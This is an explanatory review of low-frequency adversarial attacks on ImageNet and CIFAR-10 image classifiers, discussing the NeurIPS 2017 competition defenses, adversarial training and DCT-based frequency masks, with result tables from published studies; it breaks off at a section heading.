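# Low-frequency adversarial attacks against adversarially trained and denoising defenses

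## Background: adversarial attacks, image frequencies and the defenses tested

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses to make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. In photographs, it is usually a faint pattern added to the pixels, and a person can still recognize the subject. Attacks that search freely over the pixels tend to produce patterns that look like fine noise, and many defenses try to exploit this by smoothing, compressing or otherwise cleaning the image before classifying it. A low-frequency attack uses only patterns that vary slowly across the image.

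Researchers disagree about whether low-frequency attacks get past defenses that filter or denoise the input, including the winning entries of a competition that Google Brain organized for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. It is also unclear whether an attacker who can only query a classifier still saves queries by keeping to low frequencies when the classifier was trained on adversarial examples. Researchers often describe classifiers trained this way as more sensitive to low frequencies than ordinary ones.

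### Budgets and attack settings

An attacker may change an image only within a perturbation budget, written ε, since otherwise they could swap one picture for another. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) lists the usual ways to measure the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ0 norm counts the altered pixels. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, an attacker may change each color value by at most 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the organizers of the 2017 competition drew ε at random for each batch of images from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Some query attacks use the mean squared error instead, which is the squared ℓ2 norm averaged over all values. A common threshold is 0.001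 for values scaled from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a typical change of about 8/255 per value.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images on which the attack changes the prediction as intended within the budget. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts. A targeted attack must make the model predict one particular label, which is much harder on ImageNet, the standard photograph dataset with 1,000 classes.

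What the attacker knows matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, that is, how the model's loss changes with each pixel value. The simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the image, y its true label and L the training loss. Every value of x moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Multi-step attacks repeat this with smaller steps and pull the result back inside the budget after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the multi-step version that starts from a random point within the budget. The momentum iterative method, which won both attack tracks of the 2017 competition, accumulates gradients over the steps so that the perturbation works on more models.

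A transfer attack needs no access to the target model, because the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model. The share of perturbations that also work on the target ranges from a few percent to nearly all. The grey-box setting lies between white-box and transfer attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) uses the term for a perturbation computed on a model without its preprocessor and then tested on the same model with the preprocessor. Grey-box success therefore measures whether a perturbation survives a defense that the attacker ignored. An adaptive attack is a stricter test, because the attacker knows the defense and attacks the whole defended system.

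In a query attack, the attacker submits images and learns only from the model's outputs. Score-based attacks use the class scores. The attacker repeatedly adds random noise to the current image and estimates a gradient from the changes in the scores. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. The best-known, the boundary attack, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it toward the original in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong. Both kinds need many queries. Earlier attacks on ImageNet classifiers needed on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 queries per image (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018, *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*), whereas a white-box attack may need ten gradients. The literature uses "black-box" for both transfer and query attacks, which has caused some confusion because a defense can stop one and do little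 against the other.

### Images as sums of waves

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns. For one color channel X of d×d pixels, the pattern with indices j and k gets the weight

$$V_{j,k} = c_j\,c_k \sum_{a,b\,=\,0}^{d-1} \cos\frac{\pi j(2a+1)}{2d}\;\cos\frac{\pi k(2b+1)}{2d}\;X_{a,b}$$

where a and b run over the rows and columns of pixels and the factors c only fix the scale. Each weight, or coefficient, tells how much of one wave pattern the image contains. The coefficient (0,0) belongs to a flat pattern and gives the overall brightness. The coefficient (0,1) belongs to a pattern that fades once from light at one edge to dark at the opposite edge. In general an index of j fits j half-waves along that axis, so in a 299-pixel image the highest index, 298, gives a pattern that flips between light and dark at nearly every pixel. The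 transform loses nothing. There are as many coefficients as pixels, and the inverse transform returns the image exactly.

A perturbation is an array of numbers the size of the image, so the same transform applies to it. To make the perturbation smooth, an attacker transforms it, sets every coefficient outside the top-left n×n block to zero and transforms it back. Only the slow waves remain, and their sum cannot change abruptly from one pixel to the next. The set of all perturbations an attacker can build this way is the low-frequency subspace.

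Sharma and colleagues apply the mask inside the attack and compute every gradient through it, so the optimization searches only for perturbations that work after masking. Filtering a finished perturbation once would discard much of it. An attacker who can only query the model has no gradient to filter, so they draw random numbers for the top-left block of coefficients, set the rest to zero and apply the inverse transform. This gives smooth random noise to try on the target.

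In a 299×299 image, keeping 128×128 components per color channel leaves 16,384 of 89,401, or 18.3%. Block size is also commonly given as the frequency ratio r, the share of frequencies kept along each axis. In a 224×224 color image, r = 1/8 keeps 28×28 coefficients per channel, or 2,352 of the image's 150,528 dimensions (1/64). The table below lists several block sizes from the experiments. Its last column gives the shortest wavelength that remains, calculated from the half-wave rule.

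| Image side (pixels) | Block kept per channel | Dimensions kept, three channels | Share kept | Fastest wave kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 128×128 | 49,152 | 18.3% | 4.7 pixels |
| 299 | 32×32 | 3,072 | 1.1% | 19 pixels |
| 224 | 112×112 (r = 1/2) | 37,632 | 25% | 4 pixels |
| 224 | 28×28 (r = 1/8) | 2,352 | 1.6% | 17 pixels |
| 224 | 7×7 (r = 1/32) | 147 | 0.1% | 75 pixels |

"Low frequency" can mean anything from a texture that repeats every four or five pixels to a few broad blobs, so results at one block size may not hold at another.

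### Adversarial training

One family of defenses changes the classifier itself. Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

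The inner maximization finds the perturbation δ within the budget that most increases the loss for the current parameters θ, and the outer minimization adjusts θ to reduce that loss. PGD training approximates the inner maximum by running a multi-step attack on the current model for every batch. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255 with ε = 8/255. The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy under a 20-step white-box PGD attack was 45.8%.

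Computing several gradients per batch takes a lot of compute on a dataset the size of ImageNet, so early work there used one-step attacks instead. A one-step attack assumes the loss is linear near the image. Training can lower the loss on one-step examples by making the model robust, but it can also do so by curving the loss surface near each image so that the gradient no longer gives a useful attack direction. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin et al., 2017) demonstrated this effect, called gradient masking. Its Inception v3 classifier, trained on one-step examples, had an error rate of 26.6% under a white-box one-step attack at ε = 16/256. When the attacker took a small random step away from the image before computing the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%.

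Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its adversarial examples from other, pretrained models whose parameters stay fixed. The model being trained cannot weaken these examples by distorting its own gradients, as it can in one-step adversarial training, and this helps it resist transferred perturbations. On Inception-ResNet v2, the worst error over a set of transfer attacks was 44.4% without a defense, 34.5% with one-step adversarial training and 27.0% with ensemble adversarial training.

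Ensemble adversarial training does not help much against a multi-step white-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues reported error rates similar to those of the model trained with one-step attacks. The training set contains one-step perturbations of the model itself and perturbations of other models, but not the stronger ones that several gradient steps on the model would find, so training does not solve the inner maximization problem. Mądry and colleagues also objected that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for such networks, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists the one-step attack with a random start as also effective against them.

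The top four defenses in the 2017 competition all included the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 from Tramèr and colleagues. Evidence from that competition about "adversarially trained models" therefore concerns ensemble training on ImageNet and does not automatically extend to PGD training on CIFAR-10 or any other dataset.

### Input transformations

The second family of defenses leaves the classifier unchanged and processes its input first. Because perturbations look like high-frequency noise, several researchers proposed filtering them out. Kurakin and colleagues caution in a footnote that people may just notice the high frequencies more, since a blurred perturbation often has substantial low-frequency content.

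Bit-depth reduction rounds each color value to fewer levels. At 3 bits, there are 8 levels instead of 256, spaced about 36 of the original steps apart, so a small change disappears unless it pushes a value across a rounding threshold. JPEG compression applies the DCT to blocks of 8×8 pixels and rounds the high-frequency coefficients more coarsely than the low-frequency ones. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested both defenses on ImageNet in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, using 3 bits and JPEG quality 75 out of 100. Later work tested low-frequency attacks against the same settings.

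Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated outliers but barely affects gradual changes. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that a 2×2 window was almost always the best choice against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses optimization to find the smallest perturbation that works. The paper partly attributes this success to the attack's perturbations only just crossing the decision boundary, so that filtering out a small part of one moves the image back across. Xu and colleagues also used such filters to detect attacks by comparing the model's predictions before and after filtering. They detected about 85% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but only from attackers who did not account for the filter, and they gave no guarantee against adaptive attackers.

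Random resizing and padding, which placed second in 2017, changes the scale and position of the image before classification. It does not remove any particular frequency. It disrupts perturbations that depend on exact alignment with the network's filters, because the attacker cannot predict the new alignment.

The winning entry was a trained denoiser, a neural network that estimates the perturbation and subtracts it. The team, from Tsinghua University, trained it on 20,000 ImageNet images with perturbations from FGSM and its multi-step version. They trained it to minimize the difference between the classifier's internal activations on the clean image and on the denoised one, because this worked better than comparing pixels. Such a denoiser learns to remove the kinds of perturbations it was trained on, and these were not restricted in frequency. Diffusion purification, a more recent related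 defense, adds noise to the image and uses a generative model to reconstruct a clean version.

Many of these steps are hard to differentiate or involve randomness, which obstructs white-box attacks. Query attackers do not need gradients, but the processing step may remove the perturbations they try.

### Why a low-frequency attack might do better

Guo, Frank and Weinberger gave several arguments for keeping to low frequencies, and they amount to three separate explanations that predict different things.

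The search-space explanation is that a query attacker samples directions at random, and 2,352 dimensions take less exploring than 150,528. This only works if enough adversarial perturbations remain in the smaller space. On an undefended ImageNet classifier they do, provided the space isn't reduced too far. A white-box Carlini-Wagner attack at r = 1/8 still succeeded on every image, with about two and a half times the mean squared error of the unrestricted attack, but at r = 1/32 the success rate fell to 56%. If only the number of dimensions mattered, though, any subspace of the same size should work equally well, whether it holds low frequencies, high frequencies or a random selection.

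According to the filter explanation, low-frequency perturbations survive processing that destroys high-frequency ones. This fits JPEG compression and median smoothing best. Guo, Frank and Weinberger group bit-depth reduction with the low-pass filters, but that case is less clear because rounding acts on the size of the change at each pixel and has no direct connection to frequency. If the explanation is right, low-frequency attacks should have a large advantage against a model with a filter and none against a model without one.

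The sensitivity explanation is that the classifier responds most strongly to low frequencies. This is plausible for a network trained on photographs, because most of what identifies an object in a photograph lies in the low frequencies, which is why JPEG can discard so much of the rest. If the explanation is right, a low-frequency perturbation should change the output more than other perturbations of the same size, with or without a filter, and this advantage should grow or shrink as training changes which frequencies the network responds to.

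Sharma and colleagues used masks to compare low-frequency blocks with equally large sets of middle, high and random frequencies, in order to separate the search-space explanation from the others. The filter explanation does not apply to an adversarially trained classifier with no preprocessor, so any reduction in queries must come from the smaller search space or from the classifier's sensitivity. Adversarial training can change that sensitivity in ways that depend on the dataset, the training method and the budget.

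## Frequency-mask experiments on the NeurIPS 2017 competition defenses

Sharma and colleagues ran their masked attacks against the four best defenses from the 2017 competition, each of which puts a preprocessing step in front of adversarially trained classifiers.

### The competition and its four best defenses

Entrants submitted attack programs, which received images and a perturbation budget and returned perturbed images, and defense programs, which labeled the perturbed images. Attackers could not query the defenses. In the final round, Kurakin and colleagues ran 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks against 107 defenses on 5,000 images that no participant had seen. They ranked defenses by the share of images classified correctly over all attacks and budgets. After the competition, they also computed each defense's accuracy against the attack that lowered it most.

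| Place | Team | Preprocessing step | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TsAIL | Trained denoiser | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | Random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | Shear, shift, zoom and rotation | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | Median smoothing | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 56 | Organizers' baseline | None (ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 alone) | 77.3% | 1.9% |

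The averages include many weak attacks. The organizers' one-step FGSM baseline came 44th among the untargeted attacks, ahead of about half of the entries. The last column is a better guide to what a capable attacker could do, and in that column the winning defense did worse than the other three.

The rules made every attack a transfer attack, but the attackers knew more about the defenses than the rules implied. Because training an ImageNet classifier took a lot of compute, both sides used the same few public networks. The winning untargeted attack computed its perturbations on eight of them, including the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 that the top defenses relied on. Sharma and colleagues note in a footnote that this made the competition close to a grey-box setting, though the attackers usually did not know the preprocessor.

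Team iyswim enlarged each 299-pixel image to a random size of at least 310 pixels, randomly padded it with zeros to 331 pixels, and flipped it with probability one half. They averaged the predictions over 30 such versions. Team erko applied a 2×2 median filter and averaged the predictions of several adversarially trained networks.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker took the preprocessor from each entry and placed it before the same classifier, the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2, instead of attacking the entries as submitted. This makes the preprocessors comparable but leaves out the ensembles. The winning team, for example, had averaged four networks, two of them without adversarial training, and had trained a separate denoiser for each. The success rates below therefore measure the preprocessors on one network, and the complete entries might have done somewhat better or worse.

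### How the winning denoiser works

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained the denoiser to match the clean image pixel by pixel. The loss was the summed absolute difference between the denoised image x̂ and the clean image x:

$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_1$$

This removed most of the noise and hardly any of the damage. On images perturbed by 16/255, the average distance from the clean image fell from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier behind the denoiser was 13.8%, slightly below the 14.4% it reached with no denoiser. To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured the relative error at each layer l of the classifier, where f_l(x) stands for the activations of that layer:

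$$E_l = \frac{\lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert_1}$$

The small part of the perturbation that remained grew from layer to layer. At the top of the network, it was almost as large as the error from the untreated adversarial image and much larger than the error from random noise.

They then moved the comparison to the top of the classifier:

$$L_{\text{high-level}} = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$$

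The classifier's parameters stay fixed while the gradient of the loss passes back through the classifier to the denoiser. The loss penalizes leftover noise only to the extent that it changes the classifier's activations. The method needs no labels, because the clean image supplies the target. Layer l can be the last convolutional layer, which the competition entry used, or the logits, which are the class scores before conversion to probabilities. With the logits, accuracy on the same perturbed images rose to 69.2%, compared with 58.0% for an ensemble-trained Inception v3. Accuracy on clean images dropped by only half a percentage point.

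The denoiser's output images differed more from the clean originals, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial images did. Liao and colleagues concluded that the network removes part of the attack and also adds a perturbation of its own, which pushes the classifier back toward the right answer. They trained it on 210,000 adversarial images made from 30,000 photographs, using FGSM and its two-, four- and eight-step versions on three networks, at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. On 250 classes left out of training, the denoiser raised accuracy from 15.3% to 65.7% at the largest budget. It also protected a ResNet not used in its training. They did not test other kinds of perturbation, and they listed a broader set of training attacks as future work.

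Their own evaluation was also weaker than it looks. The paper calls some of its attacks white-box but acknowledges in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word, since the attacker computed them on classifiers without the denoiser, which is the grey-box setting. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker who knew about it could have computed gradients through it.

### The frequency masks

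The hypothesis was that a defense built against common attack algorithms may be vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations, because those algorithms almost always find high-frequency ones. This explanation comes from a summary of the study by RBC Borealis, the research institute where Sharma, Ding and Brubaker worked.

Sharma and colleagues ran the momentum iterative method on 299×299 images with low, middle, high and random frequency masks. Each mask kept n×n components per color channel, for n = 256, 128, 64 and 32.

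The low mask keeps the top-left n×n block. The high mask does the reverse and removes a top-left block large enough to leave n² components. Its side is

$$\sqrt{d^2 - n^2}$$

where d is the width of the image. With n = 128 this is about 270, so the high mask keeps only patterns with an index above 270 along at least one axis. These repeat every 2.2 pixels or faster along that axis.

The middle mask removes equal numbers of DCT components from below and above the band it keeps. Most DCT components are high-frequency, so most people would call this middle band high-frequency too. With n = 128, it keeps patterns whose larger index lies between about 191 and 230, which repeat every 2.6 to 3.1 pixels along the axis where they vary faster. The low mask keeps only patterns that repeat every 4.7 pixels or more, so neither mask covers the range between 3.1 and 4.7 pixels. The experiment can show that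 low-frequency patterns behave differently from high-frequency ones, but it cannot locate the boundary precisely.

The random mask keeps 29 rows and 29 columns of the DCT grid, chosen at random, and the results are averages over three draws. It still contains roughly 18% of the low-frequency block.

All tests used 1,000 images from the competition's development set. Untargeted attacks had a budget of 16/255, the largest in the competition, and ran for one or ten steps. Targeted attacks ran for ten steps with a budget of 32/255, the limit in a 2018 follow-up competition.

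For the white-box tests, Sharma and colleagues attacked the ensemble-trained network and NASNet-Large, an ordinarily trained network whose architecture was found by automated search. For the grey-box tests, they computed perturbations on the ensemble-trained network and tested them on the four versions with preprocessors. For the transfer tests, they used four sources: one or three ordinarily trained networks, and one or three adversarially trained Inception networks.

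### Low frequencies against other subspaces of the same size

The low mask beat the middle, high and random masks in every setting. Perturbations from those three masks generally did worse than unrestricted ones, so the smaller search space does not explain the low mask's advantage. Smoothing the perturbation with a spatial filter, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave much the same results as the low mask.

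This settles the matter for attacks that use gradients, the only type in the study. Sharma and colleagues also apply the conclusion to earlier work, including the query attack by Guo, Frank and Weinberger, but the experiment doesn't support going that far. Computing a gradient takes the same amount of computation whether the attacker keeps all 89,401 components per channel or 1,024, so a smaller space does little in itself to help a gradient attacker. A query attacker who samples random directions needs more queries for each additional dimension. A smaller search space could therefore save queries even if it makes no difference to gradient attacks.

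### White-box results

On the ensemble-trained network with no preprocessor, the low-frequency mask raised the success rates of the one-step untargeted attack and the ten-step targeted attack. It did not raise the success rate of the ten-step untargeted attack, where unrestricted perturbations already succeeded consistently and low-frequency ones succeeded almost as often.

Sharma and colleagues describe low-frequency perturbations as more efficient per iteration. The frequency mask helps an attacker who has few steps or a hard goal, such as a particular target label, because it limits the search to more productive directions. With enough steps for an easy goal, the attacker finds a perturbation anyway, and the mask only restricts the search. The advantage at few steps also fits what is known about ensemble adversarial training, which teaches the network to resist one-step perturbations with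 no frequency restriction. A one-step perturbation limited to low frequencies differs from those in the training set.

On NASNet-Large, the low mask did worse than the unrestricted attack. The low mask's success rates were similar on NASNet-Large and the ensemble-trained network, while the unrestricted attack did much better against NASNet-Large. Sharma and colleagues infer that adversarial training had removed vulnerabilities outside the low-frequency subspace and left those inside it mostly untouched. The two networks also have different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

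### Grey-box results

Low-frequency perturbations had their largest advantage when the attacker ignored the preprocessor. Averaged over the four preprocessors, they outperformed unrestricted perturbations by wide margins in all three tests, including the ten-step untargeted test, where the low-frequency mask had not helped against the network alone. Adding the winning denoiser did not lower the low-frequency attack's success rate, even for targeted attacks.

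The results are mainly evidence about the preprocessors and tell us little about adversarial training. With ten untargeted steps, even the unrestricted attack consistently fools the ensemble-trained network on its own, so only the preprocessor can make a difference. The four preprocessors removed much of the unrestricted perturbation but little of the low-frequency one. Replacing the ensemble-trained network with an ordinary classifier would also have tested mainly the preprocessors.

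Team erko's figures, in the report by Kurakin and colleagues, fit this reading. The team computed perturbations on four adversarially trained networks, including the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2, and fooled that network on 94.4% of images. With the median filter in front of it, the rate fell to 30.6%. When the perturbations came from seven networks without adversarial training, the filter raised the error rate from 23.8% to 30.6%. The filter disrupted perturbations fitted closely to the network behind it but did not help against those transferred from other networks. Entrants in 2017 were already exploiting the gap that Sharma and colleagues measured in 2019. Team erko reported that others had developed smoothed adversarial examples during the competition that fooled smoothing defenses 50–60% of the time and transferred well.

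The reasons for the failure probably differ between preprocessors. A 2×2 median filter barely alters waves with a period of 4.7 pixels or more, so the filter explanation is enough for median smoothing. Random resizing stretches the image by 4–11%, which can scramble a pattern that depends on individual pixels but leaves a broad blob almost unchanged. The denoiser's failure is harder to explain, since nothing in its architecture prevents it from removing low-frequency waves. It may have failed because its training set contained only unrestricted perturbations. Retraining it on low-frequency ones would have settled this, but Sharma and colleagues did not try it.

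### Transfer results

Transfer attacks give the best evidence about ensemble adversarial training itself, because the method was designed to resist them. The table gives the success rates Sharma and colleagues measured for untargeted ten-step attacks with a budget of 16/255. The low-frequency rows use n = 128. The first results column is for NASNet-Large, the second is for the ensemble-trained network alone, and the last four add the preprocessors to that network.

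| Source of the perturbation | Frequencies | NASNet-Large | Ensemble-trained | + denoiser | + random resizing | + geometric changes | + median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | All | 30% | 9% | 7.3% | 9% | 11% | 12% |
| One ordinary network | Low | 27% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 21% | 16% |
| Three ordinary networks | All | 70% | 18% | 21% | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| Three ordinary networks | Low | 65% | 46% | 48% | 43% | 46% | 43% |
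| One adversarially trained network | All | 7.9% | 7.8% | 4.1% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| One adversarially trained network | Low | 39% | 37% | 36% | 34% | 37% | 35% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | All | 19% | 13% | 5.8% | 13% | 16% | 18% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | Low | 62% | 60% | 60% | 55% | 54% | 59% |

Restricting perturbations to low frequencies raised the average success rate over the 20 pairs of a source and a defended target from about 13% to 39%. With a single step, the rate rose from about 8% to 22%. The denoiser cut the success rate of unrestricted perturbations from three adversarially trained networks from 13% to 5.8%. Low-frequency perturbations from the same source succeeded 60% of the time with or without the denoiser. In the other low-frequency rows, the denoiser changed the rate by at most two points.

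None of this carried over to targeted attacks, where low-frequency perturbations, like unrestricted ones, failed to make the defended models predict the chosen label. Targeted attacks rarely transferred between networks at the time. One of the best teams in the competition's targeted track found that perturbations computed on a single network almost never produced the chosen label on another.

Sharma and colleagues found that restricting perturbations to low frequencies did not help when both the source and target networks had ordinary training. The success rate fell from 30% to 27% with one source network and from 70% to 65% with three.

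The low-frequency restriction also helped when the perturbations came from adversarially trained networks and the target was undefended. It raised the success rate on NASNet-Large from 7.9% to 39% in one case and from 19% to 62% in another. NASNet-Large had no defense to exploit, so these gains must come from better perturbations. Without the restriction, attacks on an adversarially trained Inception v3 transferred to NASNet-Large only 7.9% of the time, compared with 30% for an ordinary Inception v3. Gradient masking may be the reason, since perturbations that follow distorted gradients may not work on other networks. Keeping to low frequencies may then help the attacker avoid the distorted directions. Sharma and colleagues did not test this, but if it is right, some of the gain in the lower half of the table is due to the weakness of the unrestricted attack.

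The paper's claim that defended models are "roughly as vulnerable" as undefended ones also depends on the source networks. It holds for perturbations from adversarially trained networks, which succeed 62% of the time on NASNet-Large and 60% on the ensemble-trained network. Perturbations from three ordinary networks succeed 65% of the time on NASNet-Large and 46% on the ensemble-trained network, so the defended network still resists about three in ten of the perturbations that work on the undefended one. This benefit is much smaller than under the unrestricted attack, where the rates were 70% and 18%.

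### CIFAR-10

Sharma and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on CIFAR-10 with the PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues, which misclassifies 12.9% of clean test images. They tested only the low-frequency mask, using ten steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on 1,000 images.

| Components kept per channel | White-box | Transfer from an adversarially trained network | Transfer from an ordinary network |
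|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24×24 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16×16 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8×8 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4×4 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

Restricting the perturbation's frequency components never raised the success rate. In the white-box column, the rate fell at every step, from 54.6% with all components to 26.5% with 4×4. These rates appear to include images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The unrestricted white-box rate is close to the error rate that Mądry and colleagues reported under PGD, and the rates in the last column stay just above the network's clean error. Perturbations from an ordinary network therefore had almost no effect at any frequency.

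The unrestricted white-box attack raises error about 42 points above the clean error, and the attack with 16×16 components raises it about 34, so a quarter of the components produces 80% of the effect. Even the 4×4 block, which is 1.6% of the components and contains no wave shorter than 21 pixels, adds about 14 points, a third of the effect. Much of this network's vulnerability lies at low frequencies, but restricting a white-box attack to them does not make it stronger. Without middle, high and random masks for comparison, the table cannot show whether low frequencies are more effective than other subspaces of the same size. Direct measurements of the sensitivity of PGD-trained models are better suited to that question.

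Sharma and colleagues attribute the contrast with ImageNet to image size, arguing that a 32×32 image has too few frequencies for low and high ones to be very different. The smallest block in the ImageNet experiments, 32×32, is as large as the entire CIFAR-10 spectrum. But the training method also changed, from ensemble training with one-step examples to PGD training, and the budget fell from 16/255 to 8/255. Any of these three differences could have removed the low-frequency advantage. PGD training is a serious candidate because its multi-step attack runs on the current model with no frequency restriction and can find low-frequency weaknesses wherever they raise the loss. The study did not test a PGD-trained ImageNet network, which would have helped to separate the explanations.

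### Do the defenses depend on attacks being high-frequency?

The study's best-known conclusion is that the robustness of the leading ImageNet defenses relies on adversarial perturbations being high-frequency. The evidence for the preprocessors is strong within the grey-box and transfer settings. Four different methods all lost most of their protective effect when the attacker smoothed the perturbation, even without knowing which method was in place. There is little reason to expect much from such a defense against an adaptive attacker, who could do at least as well.

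For adversarial training, the conclusion covers only the ensemble-trained network. In the abstract of their first preprint, Sharma and colleagues describe defended models "based on (ensemble) adversarial training." The published abstract omits "ensemble," so readers can easily take the result to be about adversarial training in general. The one PGD-trained network in the study, on CIFAR-10, did not show this weakness.

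At a budget of 16/255, perturbations from the low mask with n ≤ 128 are visible, although a person would still give the image the same label. Unrestricted perturbations of the same size are much harder to see. The transfer table therefore compares visible low-frequency perturbations with nearly invisible unrestricted ones, which are equal only in the ℓ∞ norm. The comparison is still a valid test of the defenses, because the competition defined the budget in that norm. But the results don't show how the defenses would perform against low-frequency perturbations too faint to notice, and the study has no ImageNet results at smaller budgets. RBC Borealis presents the visibility as a problem with the norm, since researchers had commonly assumed that all perturbations within 16/255 were imperceptible.

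Sharma and colleagues leave open why ensemble training protected low frequencies so poorly. Robustness there may be intrinsically harder because a classifier needs low frequencies to recognize objects and cannot simply learn to ignore them. If so, adding masked perturbations to the training set should reduce accuracy on clean images or fail to help much. Alternatively, the one-step attacks used in training may produce low-frequency perturbations too rarely for the network to learn from them. In that case, adding masked perturbations should close the gap with few drawbacks.

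## Which image frequencies classifiers are sensitive to, before and after adversarial training

Researchers have directly measured which frequencies a classifier is most sensitive to, with and without adversarial training, which the masked attacks on CIFAR-10 could not show. Several concluded that adversarial training shifts a classifier's sensitivity from high frequencies to low ones. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found this shift on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they found that classifiers were already more sensitive to low and middle frequencies before adversarial training. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group measured sensitivity.

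### Fourier heat maps

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, add a single wave to each test image and record how often the classifier gets it wrong. They use the discrete Fourier transform, a close relative of the DCT whose frequencies count whole cycles across the image instead of half-waves. For each frequency (i, j) they take the wave pattern U with that frequency, scale it to an ℓ2 norm of 1 and add it to each color channel X:

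$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here v sets the size of the perturbation, and r is randomly +1 or −1. The error rate over the test images gives one point of the heat map, and repeating the test for every frequency fills in the rest. The lowest frequencies are at the center.

Yin and colleagues used v = 4 on CIFAR-10, which changes a typical color value by about 32/255, and v = 15.7 on ImageNet, which changes it by about 18/255. Both changes are much larger than the budgets in most adversarial experiments, but they aren't optimized to fool the model, so each does far less damage than an attack of the same size. Because the heat map averages over images and over the two signs, it cannot show what happens when an attacker combines many weak waves and picks the worst sign for each.

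The error rate also includes images that the classifier gets wrong without noise. This makes adversarially trained networks look worse, because their clean accuracy is lower. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, avoided this problem by testing only images that the model classified correctly.

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that a normally trained network was highly sensitive to every frequency except the very lowest. Adversarial training made the network much more robust to high frequencies but somewhat less robust to the lowest. They tested the lowest frequencies with random noise confined to the nine lowest of the 1,024 frequencies, which are a uniform change in brightness and waves with at most one cycle along each axis. The normally trained network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially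 trained one. The noise was very strong, typically changing each pixel value by about 64/255.

Their ImageNet heat maps compare ordinary training with two kinds of data augmentation but include no adversarially trained network, so any claim that cites them for the effect of adversarial training on ImageNet is extrapolating from CIFAR-10.

### Gradients sorted by frequency

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) proves that the Fourier transform of a network's pixel gradient gives the network's response to each wave. The proof works for any transform that preserves lengths, including the DCT with suitable scaling. One backward pass therefore covers all frequencies, whereas a heat map needs a separate test for each.

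To compute what they call Fourier sensitivity, they take the gradient of the loss for one image and average it over the three color channels. They then apply the Fourier transform and square the size of each coefficient, which gives its power P(u,v). Frequencies at the same distance k from the center of the spectrum form a ring. They add up the power in each ring and divide by the total:

$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} P(u,v)}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1} P(u,v)}$$

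The final profile is the average over 1,000 validation images.

Dividing by the total removes the overall strength of the response, so a network that becomes ten times less sensitive at every frequency keeps the same profile. The sum leaves out the zero frequency, which is a uniform change in brightness. Averaging over color channels cancels the response to patterns that brighten one channel and darken another. Like any gradient, the profile describes only the response to tiny changes.

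Maiya and colleagues use a similar quantity, which they call perturbation gradients. They run a PGD attack, take the gradient of the highest class score with respect to the perturbation, and apply the DCT. They then arrange the result as 64 frequencies, laid out like an 8×8 JPEG block, and average over the validation set. The published maps use histogram equalization, which spreads the values evenly over the available shades. This makes faint patterns visible but hides the magnitudes, so the maps also show only which frequencies matter most within one network.

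### Attacks confined to part of the spectrum

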